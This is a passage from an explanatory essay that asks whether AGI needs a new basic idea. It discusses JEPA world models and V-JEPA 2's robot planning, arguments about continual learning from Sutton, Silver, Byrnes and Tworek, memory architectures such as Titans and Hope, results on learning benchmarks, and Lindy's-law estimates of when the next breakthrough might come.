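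A newer method, SIGReg, adds a penalty to the error. It projects the representations of many inputs onto random directions and compares the results with a standard bell curve, as *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026) explains. Identical representations have no spread in any direction, so they get a large penalty.

### Planning with a robot arm

Watching video teaches a JEPA how scenes usually change, but not what its own actions will do. For that, developers add the action to the predictor's input, so that it estimates the next representation z from the current one and an action a:

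ẑₖ₊₁ = P(zₖ, aₖ)

A robot can then plan towards a goal given as a picture. The software encodes the current camera image and the goal image, tries many random sequences of actions in the model, and measures how close each predicted result is to the goal. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun notes that they have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s.

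Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. The robot data had no rewards or task labels. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory.

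For comparison, they tested Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations. Octo had learned from more than a million demonstrations, and the team trained it further on the dataset the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
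| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did much better on most tasks, although it was trained on little robot data and nothing from these laboratories. The exact percentages are uncertain, since with ten trials a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate from about 45% to 97%. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up a box and placing it than at just grasping one.

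People also did the hardest part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place, and the software moved from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Assran and colleagues say that planning further ahead is difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and because errors accumulate when the predictor works from its own predictions. LeCun raises the same objection about accumulating errors against language models. The remedy in both cases is to check against reality along the way, as the robot does by taking a new picture after every move.

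V-JEPA 2 doesn't learn like a child either, since it trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The video had a much lower resolution than human vision, but V-JEPA 2 still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. A JEPA may be a better way to learn from video and still not explain why people need so little experience.

### What has come since

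Newer systems are smaller and simpler. LeWorldModel, from 2026, trains its encoder and predictor together from the start and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. In *UniJEPA*'s (2026) comparison, LeWorldModel planned about six times as fast as V-JEPA 2 and succeeded almost as often, 68.9% of the time against 71.2%. UniJEPA reached 75.8% at nearly the same speed as LeWorldModel. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a network that proposes promising actions, so the planner doesn't have to start from random ones. These are useful refinements of the JEPA approach, but they don't solve planning at several levels.

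In October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a JEPA on text and measured how closely its representations matched those of a vision model. For each image and its matching text, they took the ten most similar images in the vision model and the ten most similar texts in the text model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was 18.4% for the JEPA, which had 109 million parameters, and 15.4% for the best language model they tested, which had 72 billion. When they trained both kinds of model on the same texts, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with the vision model.

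The JEPA learned from pairs of texts describing the same scene, so it could ignore the wording and keep the content. A language model learns from the start of a document and its continuation, which share a style as well as a subject. Ignoring the wording seems to be an advantage for linking text to images. But a language model needs to keep track of wording to write, and this test penalizes it for keeping that information. Nobody has shown that the small JEPA can reason, program or do anything else that makes large language models useful.

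LeCun's group has also worked on cause and effect. According to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026), Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku released *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) on 18 November. The paper is about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently under the same hidden conditions, such as a current pushing a boat. It proves that a world model can't work this out just by learning from what actually happened, however much data it has. The data never contain two different actions under the same hidden conditions, so they can't show which outcome of one action corresponds to which outcome of another.

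The proposed solution adds an assumption from physics, that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Suppose the model predicts that heading east for a minute takes the boat to (10, 0), and heading north takes it to (0, 10). The boat heads east but ends up at (10, 3), so the current must have pushed it 3 metres north. Had it headed north instead, it would have reached about

(10, 3) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (0, 13)

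The correction fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. If a worn motor delivers only 80% of its power, the boat heading east reaches (8, 0). The same sum then gives (−2, 10) for a boat heading north, but the right answer is (0, 8).

In four simulated environments, the method raised the share of variation in true outcomes that the model could explain from 38–46% to 86–96%. It needs no retraining, only the observed result and two predictions from an ordinary world model. That makes it a refinement of such models, and it could work with others too. The results also show that switching from words to video doesn't automatically give a system an understanding of cause and effect.

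The news outlet Transformer reports that AMI Labs hopes models of this kind will eventually help with abstract plans, such as launching a product in a new market. The company has published research, including the October paper, which lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for both authors. But its co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said in September that the company was still in its research phase and had no products or timetable to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. AMI Labs is less than a year old, so the lack of a product means little, but there is also no public evidence yet that a JEPA can plan something like a product launch as well as it can plan tabletop tasks.

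### The generative rivals

Other companies train world models to produce the video itself. Google DeepMind is pursuing this approach with Genie 3, according to Investor.bg's *Забравете ChatGPT и Claude*. Runway, which makes video-generation software, released a robot-control model called Praxis-1 in September 2026. Its co-chief executive, Germanidis, argues in *Runway* that robot data is scarce but video is practically unlimited, so it makes sense to train on video first and then adapt the model to each robot. Assran and colleagues give nearly the same reason for V-JEPA 2.

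The best direct comparison comes from the JEPA team's robot tests. The team adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, to the same arm and used it to plan in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, whereas V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many possibilities at each step. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50%, and Cosmos failed every time. The speed difference follows from V-JEPA 2 not having to generate video. The difference in success rates is less informative, because the JEPA team adapted Cosmos themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

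An advantage of generating video is that people can see where the prediction goes wrong. PAN 2, an open model that a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, tries to combine the two approaches. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video so that people can compare it with what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

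LeCun's rejection of generative training also looks too sweeping now. In 2024 he cited masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of an image, as an example of what doesn't work. *Counterfactual World Models* includes one among its encoders and still gets good results by predicting that encoder's representations. So how an encoder was trained may matter less than whether the model predicts in representation space.

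Robots in factories may not need either kind of world model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Developers built earlier Gemini Robotics models by extending language models to control robots. If they built the new one the same way, known methods already handle some physical work well. But sorting parts on a production line is much more predictable than working in an unfamiliar kitchen, and we can infer little from the result about how quickly the system could learn a new job.

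### A new paradigm or a new objective?

V-JEPA 2 has a lot in common with a language model.

| | Language model | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Transformers for both encoder and predictor |
| Pre-training data | Mostly text from the web | Mostly video from the web |
| What it predicts | The next token | The representation of hidden regions |
| Later training | Human feedback and reinforcement learning | Prediction of the effects of a robot's actions |
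| How it solves a problem | Writes a chain of thought | Searches for actions that lead to the goal |

JEPA keeps the transformer and pre-training on a huge amount of unlabelled data. It mainly changes what the network predicts, which makes it look more like a new training objective than a new paradigm. Balestriero and LeCun's own mathematics supports this reading, because they show that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA, with badly chosen pairs. However, their analysis doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, which world models need.

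Planning by search is a bigger departure from how language models work. If AGI turned out to depend on systems that simulate the results of their actions before choosing one, it would be fair to call that a new concept, even though engineers have used model predictive control for decades. Reasoning models were made of old parts too. No frontier language model is known to depend on a JEPA, but developers already use JEPAs as components of other systems. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a robot model that also uses JEPA features as a component.

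How much this matters for AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. If it means a system that can do almost any intellectual task, it doesn't have to load a dishwasher, so LeCun could be right about robots while language models still reach AGI. An engineer or a surgeon does need to understand how objects behave, but text and images might teach enough of that for many purposes. LeCun's claim about AGI therefore also requires that learning to predict the physical world improves abstract planning, as AMI Labs hopes it will.

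It is also unclear how JEPAs would perform at larger scale. Increasing V-JEPA 2's encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average score on six tests of visual understanding by 1.5 points, and using 11 times as many videos raised it by 1 point. Those gains are modest, and the encoder is still far smaller than the largest language models. A more informative experiment would train a JEPA and a generative model at several sizes, using the same video and computing power, and then connect each to the same language model. If the JEPA's advantage grew with size and carried over to planning tasks that don't involve physical objects, JEPA would start to look like a missing concept for AGI.

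## Learning from experience after training: continual learning and the case made by Sutton, Silver and Byrnes

A robot running V-JEPA 2 plans its movements but doesn't get better with practice, because its weights stay fixed while it works. Language models have the same limitation, because developers freeze their weights before release and nothing a user tells the model afterwards changes them. When Claude appears to remember earlier conversations, it is looking up information it has stored in a separate database, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Continual learning would let a model improve through its work, as an employee does.

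### Why updating a model can erase old skills

The obvious solution is to keep training the model on whatever happens to it, but this can make it forget what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on sums that involved adding two. After one round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the old sums correctly. For a while it also got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

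It can happen with only two weights. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. It now has to output 1 for (1, 0) as well. Gradient descent on the new example alone raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero.

| | Weights | Output for old example (should be 1) | Output for new example (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
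| Before the update | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on the new example alone | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 |
| After training on both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the table had room for both examples, but it forgot the old one because that example no longer contributed to the error. Mixing old examples with the new one solved the problem. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, instead describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size must discard something to make room for new information.

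Developers already mix old data with new. Retraining a frontier model from scratch is very expensive, but a small update needn't be. An employee who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 10 million tokens in a working year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so training it on these tokens once would take about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern AI chip can do that in a few hours. Even with a hundred old tokens for every new one, the update would take a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training.

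Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires even fewer resources. It adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model and trains only those. According to Transformer, each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but the method works poorly for large new skills.

So computing power probably isn't the main obstacle. A year of work doesn't come labeled with the right answers, and somebody has to decide what the model should learn from it. Companies also have a safety reason to freeze the weights, because malicious users could teach racism to a model that updated itself after every conversation.

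### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that intelligence means achieving goals in the world. He argued that an intelligent system tries things, sees what happens and changes its behaviour, whereas a language model learns what people said in various situations. He doesn't consider next-token prediction a real goal because it doesn't change anything in the world.

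He also argued that a model gets no feedback in normal use, since nobody tells it what the right reply would have been. Patel suggested that imitation could at least give a model a good first guess, which it could then improve through experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a guess has to be about something, and that without a goal there is no right answer for it to approximate.

Patel pointed out that models trained to solve mathematical problems do have a goal. Sutton replied that mathematics mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. But he thinks that whenever they have tried this, they have become attached to the human knowledge and lost to methods that make better use of computing power.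 This is the theme of his influential 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson".

Go supports Sutton's case, because AlphaGo learned partly from human games and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without them. His case is weaker for language, since no system has learned to hold a conversation or write a program from its own experience alone. His claim that models never adjust to surprises is also too strong, because GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by trying actions and seeing the results. He is right that its weights didn't change, so without a record of the games it would have had to start again.

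Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which is too complicated for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. Most of the intellectual tasks in the definition of AGI depend on imitation, though it may be a small addition in evolutionary terms.

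In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He compared imitation to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that work more like the systems Sutton imagines.

Sutton's position sounds a little softer now. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, a former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations.

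Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a method he helped develop. It regularly resets a small number of little-used units to new random weights. But he and his colleagues designed it mainly for a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn new things over a long series of tasks. A cure for forgetting would also have to protect the units that hold old skills.

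### Learning before the result is known

Sutton's best-known method, temporal-difference learning, lets an agent learn while a task is still going on. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it can expect from each situation s. When it moves to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, which is usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one that takes the latest step into account.

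Suppose an agent runs a shop and estimates that a customer who asks for a quote will bring in $40 of profit. It sends one such customer a sample that costs $2, and the customer replies with detailed questions. The agent estimates that a customer at that stage will bring in $60. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the difference is −2 + 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 12, so the agent raises its original estimate by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, to $41.20.

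The agent has learned something even though nobody has bought anything yet. If the customer then leaves without buying, the estimate for the later stage falls from $60 to $54, since 60 + 0.1 × (0 − 60) = 54. The next time a customer goes from a quotation to detailed questions, the agent will use the lower figure. To choose an action, it can compare the estimated values of the situations its possible actions would lead to.

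By contrast, R1-Zero wrote 16 complete answers to the same question, and a program then compared each one with a known answer. Everyday work rarely allows this. An agent can't conduct the same negotiation 16 times and see which attempt went best. Temporal-difference learning needs only one stream of events, which never has to end. This is probably why Sutton considers it a better model of how animals learn. Transformer reports that he and Andrew Barto described the method in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it.

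Developers could apply this method to language models, though, by using the update to train the value function that Sutskever mentioned, which is the same kind of estimate. The update also doesn't prevent forgetting. When DeepMind used it to teach a neural network Atari games in 2013, the remedy was again to mix old data with new. The program stored past moves and kept retraining on random samples of them.

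### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, shares much of Sutton's outlook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will soon learn mostly from their own actions and that this data will far exceed everything people have written. An agent would work within one long stream of events rather than answer separate questions, and could pursue goals over months or years. It would act through computers, laboratory instruments and robots as well as conversation. It might also learn to think in a way that is more efficient than human language.

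The agent's rewards would come from the results of its actions rather than from people's opinions of them. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent which learns only from human ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters underestimate. If a user asked for help getting fit, a second neural network could compute a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user could then say whether the results were satisfactory, and the system would adjust the reward.

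Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, most of them based on human work, and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker responds almost at once, but a fitness agent might get one useful result per user each month, and other changes in the user's life would affect that result. With a million users, the agent would need more than eight years to collect 100 million results. Sample efficiency is therefore much more important outside mathematics.

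Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data was slowing. That described early 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster. They were right that reinforcement learning would lead to discoveries in mathematics, although it built on human text to do so.

Their paper is more moderate about the need for new concepts than Sutton's interview five months later. They believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, "already provides a sufficiently powerful foundation". This is close to saying that known concepts are enough with refinements, though how close depends on how novel the suitable algorithms turn out to be.

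Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 investors valued the company at $5 billion and it planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

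### Byrnes on imitation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, that a model can't pick up people's way of learning by imitating them, however well it does so. One might hope that it could, because human writing comes from people who kept learning all their lives.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of DeepMind's Atari program as the program learns the game Breakout over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it imitate the whole process from the beginning. It might copy a beginner or an expert quite well, but to copy the improvement, it would have to reproduce the effects of the program's million weight changes without changing any of its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will have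 learned after a million steps is to run it for a million steps.

Byrnes argues that notes or a longer context cannot replace continual learning, though many people hope they can. He says these people confuse keeping track of information with building new knowledge. In his view, no set of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

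As a test, Byrnes suggests training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A model must work through this chain within a fixed number of layers, and must do so again for every token it writes. A person who has studied the books for a month doesn't have to start from the beginning each time.

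In the comments, another researcher replied that written reasoning gets around the limit on layers. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation tailored to itself, and read that explanation in its early layers when it moves on to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write better explanations. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook that the model would still have to make sense of from scratch.

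The channel is narrow, since a token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers a model computes at each position. But a thousand tokens can carry a thousand times as much, and reasoning models already use written steps to solve problems they can't solve in one pass. They mostly do so with concepts they learned in pre-training, so their success doesn't settle the dispute. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

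Even if Byrnes is right, his argument doesn't show that AGI needs a new concept. He says it doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that keeps training its model on new experience, because then gradient descent would do the learning. The researcher who replied to Byrnes added that AI might automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, since the relevant fields already have well-developed concepts. Byrnes's argument matters most for a system that works alone for decades and has to build new fields.

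### Tworek's change of course

Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, comes from the other side of this debate. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that when a model fails at a task, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". He sees no good way for models to update what they know after a failure, and he wouldn't call a model AGI unless it could work its way out of difficulties. R1-Zero, for example, had no good way to learn from questions it always got wrong.

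Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. The company aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reported in August that it was seeking up to $500 million. If the new algorithms and architectures both worked and proved necessary for AGI, the known concepts would not have been enough. The company's plans are good evidence that someone who knows the current methods very well doubts them, but they can't show that better ones exist.

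### The case for notes and retraining

Other insiders expect the problem to be much easier to solve. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

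Developers already have several substitutes. Some models can keep one or two million tokens in context. Retrieval lets a model search a much larger store of documents and add the relevant passages to its context. Agents can also write notes for later, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude can save facts about their users. Written memory also has the advantage of surviving a change of model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with frozen weights could learn from stored feedback on their earlier work, and that these records also helped when a different model used them. A company that relied on customised weights would lose this advantage whenever it switched models.

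Retraining can add facts too. Inc. Russia describes Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They used a second language model to turn the scenarios into news articles, questions and examples of right and wrong answers, then trained the models further on this material. After this, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% using one of the best alternative methods. But the retrained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better.

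The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% by editing its own weights. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. In a similar experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a tiny change seems unlikely to have added much knowledge, so it probably brought out ability that the small model already had.

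### Weights that change during use

Google's Titans design, from December 2024, keeps the main model frozen but gives it a memory, a small neural network M whose weights change as the model reads. For each new token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and M predicts v from k. A step of gradient descent then reduces the error, ‖M(k) − v‖². A surprising token produces a large error and therefore a large change in M's weights, while old contents gradually fade.

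This is less of a departure than it sounds. If the memory is a single matrix S that predicts v as Sᵀk, one step of gradient descent gives

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

where β is the step size. Apart from the fading of old contents, this is how Kimi K3's linear attention layers write in the difference between a new value and the one they already hold. So a model near the frontier already uses a simple learning rule while it reads. Titans replaces the matrix with a network that can store more complicated patterns.

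Google tested Titans with up to 760 million parameters and reported that it could handle more than 2 million tokens. Titans also beat GPT-4 on a test that requires combining facts scattered through very long texts. These tests measure memory for a text, and a system could do well on them without getting better at a job.

*Nested Learning* extends the idea by treating a model as a set of memories that update at different speeds. Its Hope architecture combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a range of faster and slower memories. The brain seems to do something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the neocortex learning more slowly. *Nested Learning* reports that Hope improved continual learning and remained competitive as a general language model. If a design like this became essential to frontier models, it could reasonably be called a new concept, even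 though gradient descent and linear attention already contain much of the idea.

### Tests of learning on the job

Until recently, most tests of memory checked whether a system could recall something, not whether it got better at its work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests improvement directly in six fields, including programming, disease forecasting and sales. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

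The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves through experience. If its score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained 25.4% when it kept everything in its context, but only 18.2% when it kept notes. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, or relied too heavily on their latest experience.

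A gain of 100% is probably impossible, since even a perfect learner has to explore the database first. The models are also several generations old. More recent ones did much better on *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games released in October. The games have hidden and often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. The gain here is the rise in average score from the first two or three attempts to the last two or three.

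| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, with past games added to its prompt | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, without memory of past games | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

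The first three models in the table used OpenCode, software that let them review old games and run calculations when they chose. Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human still reached the highest score, partly by trying more varied strategies. But Opus 5.5 had a higher average and improved slightly more with practice. Without memory, Opus 5 didn't improve, so the other versions were learning from experience even though their weights were frozen. This is strong evidence that models can learn from their mistakes, at least over ten games.

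Professional work remains harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on projects designed by more than 50 experts. Each project has five levels, with later assignments building on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of projects. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would do about the same, passing about 46% of the levels and completing about 24% of projects (0.75⁵). Either experience did little to help with later levels, or it helped only enough to offset their greater difficulty. Across 17 systems, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. With a few weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction doesn't seem to have come true for public models.

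The results also suggest that notes may not be enough. Sonnet 4.6 learned most when it kept its full experience, and so did Kimi K3 in a comparison of memory methods on the text games. Summaries can turn a wrong guess into a firm rule. In one game, Opus 5 failed to make a gem and then wrote itself an instruction to avoid many other combinations, one of which would have worked. But a year of work won't fit in a million-token context, so an agent will need summaries or retrieval. Better models may solve this, since Opus 5 scored higher with two methods that condense experience than with the full record.

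### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would give several versions of the same model an unfamiliar job for a year. One version would have only notes and retrieval, one would also retrain every night on its own experience mixed with old data, and one would use a new learning rule such as Hope's. All would get the same amount of computing, and a few newly hired people would do the job for comparison. Every month, the researchers would test each version on new problems from the job and on its old skills.

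If the version that takes notes or the version retrained nightly kept pace with the new employees all year without damaging its old skills, continual learning would need only refinement, and Google DeepMind would look right to have classed it as an evolution. If both levelled off after a few weeks, however much computing power they had, while the version with the new rule kept improving, that would be good evidence that a new concept is needed. If the version with the new rule levelled off too, the failure of the first two would be weaker evidence, because their developers might just have written bad software for taking notes or choosing training examples.

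Byrnes's linear algebra test would be quicker. If a model with frozen weights could build on textbooks placed in its context, his strongest claim would be wrong. If it failed, researchers should train it on the same textbooks by ordinary gradient descent and try again. If it then succeeded, Byrnes would be right about context, but AGI could still work with regular retraining. The view that the known concepts are enough would face a harder problem if a model could learn linear algebra from a textbook by either method but could never have invented it, however long it worked.

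## Whether and when another basic idea will arrive

If AGI needs a new concept, for continual learning or anything else, the delay depends on how soon somebody finds it. Known methods might instead reach AGI first, and the next basic idea would then come too late to matter. People have forecast both outcomes, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Why there might not be one

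Nine years after *Attention Is All You Need*, no other design has displaced the transformer at the frontier, although hybrids such as Kimi K3 have replaced much of its attention. The news outlet Transformer interviewed people who think scaling is a dead end, but found little hard evidence that it would stop working soon. Companies therefore have little reason to abandon scaling. Training a familiar design at a larger scale will probably produce a better model, whereas an untried design could fail completely in a frontier-sized run.

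A rival design also has to beat a transformer that people have spent years improving. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants made a small transformer train about 15 times faster. A new design that was five times as efficient as the original transformer, but had none of this tuning, would look only a third as efficient as the tuned version in its first test. Some improvements, such as better rules for adjusting the weights, would carry over to the new design, so the handicap should be smaller than this.

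These are good reasons not to switch to a new design, but looking for one takes far fewer resources than switching. OpenAI got its first convincing results with reasoning models in 2023, when larger pre-training runs still seemed to be producing worthwhile gains. Google has published Titans and Hope. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence have together raised about $4 billion, and 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that Tworek and a former leader of Google's model work both left to pursue next-generation architectures. Since capable people have been looking, nine years without a successor is some evidence that one is hard to find.

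### Alexander's calculation

Scott Alexander's May 2026 blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and asks how big the missing idea would have to be. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The sceptics mostly agree. LeCun wants to replace language models but keep deep learning, and Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander concludes that the missing idea is probably about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

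To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Suppose an idea has been dominant for a years and will be dominant for T years in total. If we are equally likely to be at any point in that period, then a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The idea lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). The probability of this is

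P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

Setting the probability of survival to one half gives t = a, so the median wait for a successor equals the idea's present age. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within a third of that age. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something as important is nine years, with a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years and a 25% chance within a little over five.

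He concludes that even someone sure that language models will fail should assign a 25% chance to the missing idea arriving within three to five years. Many believers in language models expect AGI in about the same time.

The answer changes a lot with the starting date.

| Latest idea of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
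| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Neural networks, 1958 | 68 years | 23 years | 68 years | 7% |

Alexander's own list of landmarks includes reasoning in 2024. The rule doesn't determine which row to use, but anyone who considers reasoning as basic as the transformer should count from 2024 and expect another such idea by about 2028.

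Alexander's answer to one objection also undermines the rule. The objection is that the next idea might be harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But if advances arrive at a constant rate, the time since the last one doesn't help predict the wait for the next.

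Another method assumes that big ideas arrive at a constant rate. If the transformer and reasoning models are the two big ideas of the 16 years since 2010, the average is one every eight years. The chance of at least one more in the next t years is then 1 − e^(−t/8), which is 31% in three years and 68% in nine. Alexander's rule, which is based on Lindy's law, gives 25% and 50%. The two methods give roughly similar estimates for the next few years, but Alexander's rule gives a much higher chance of a very long wait.

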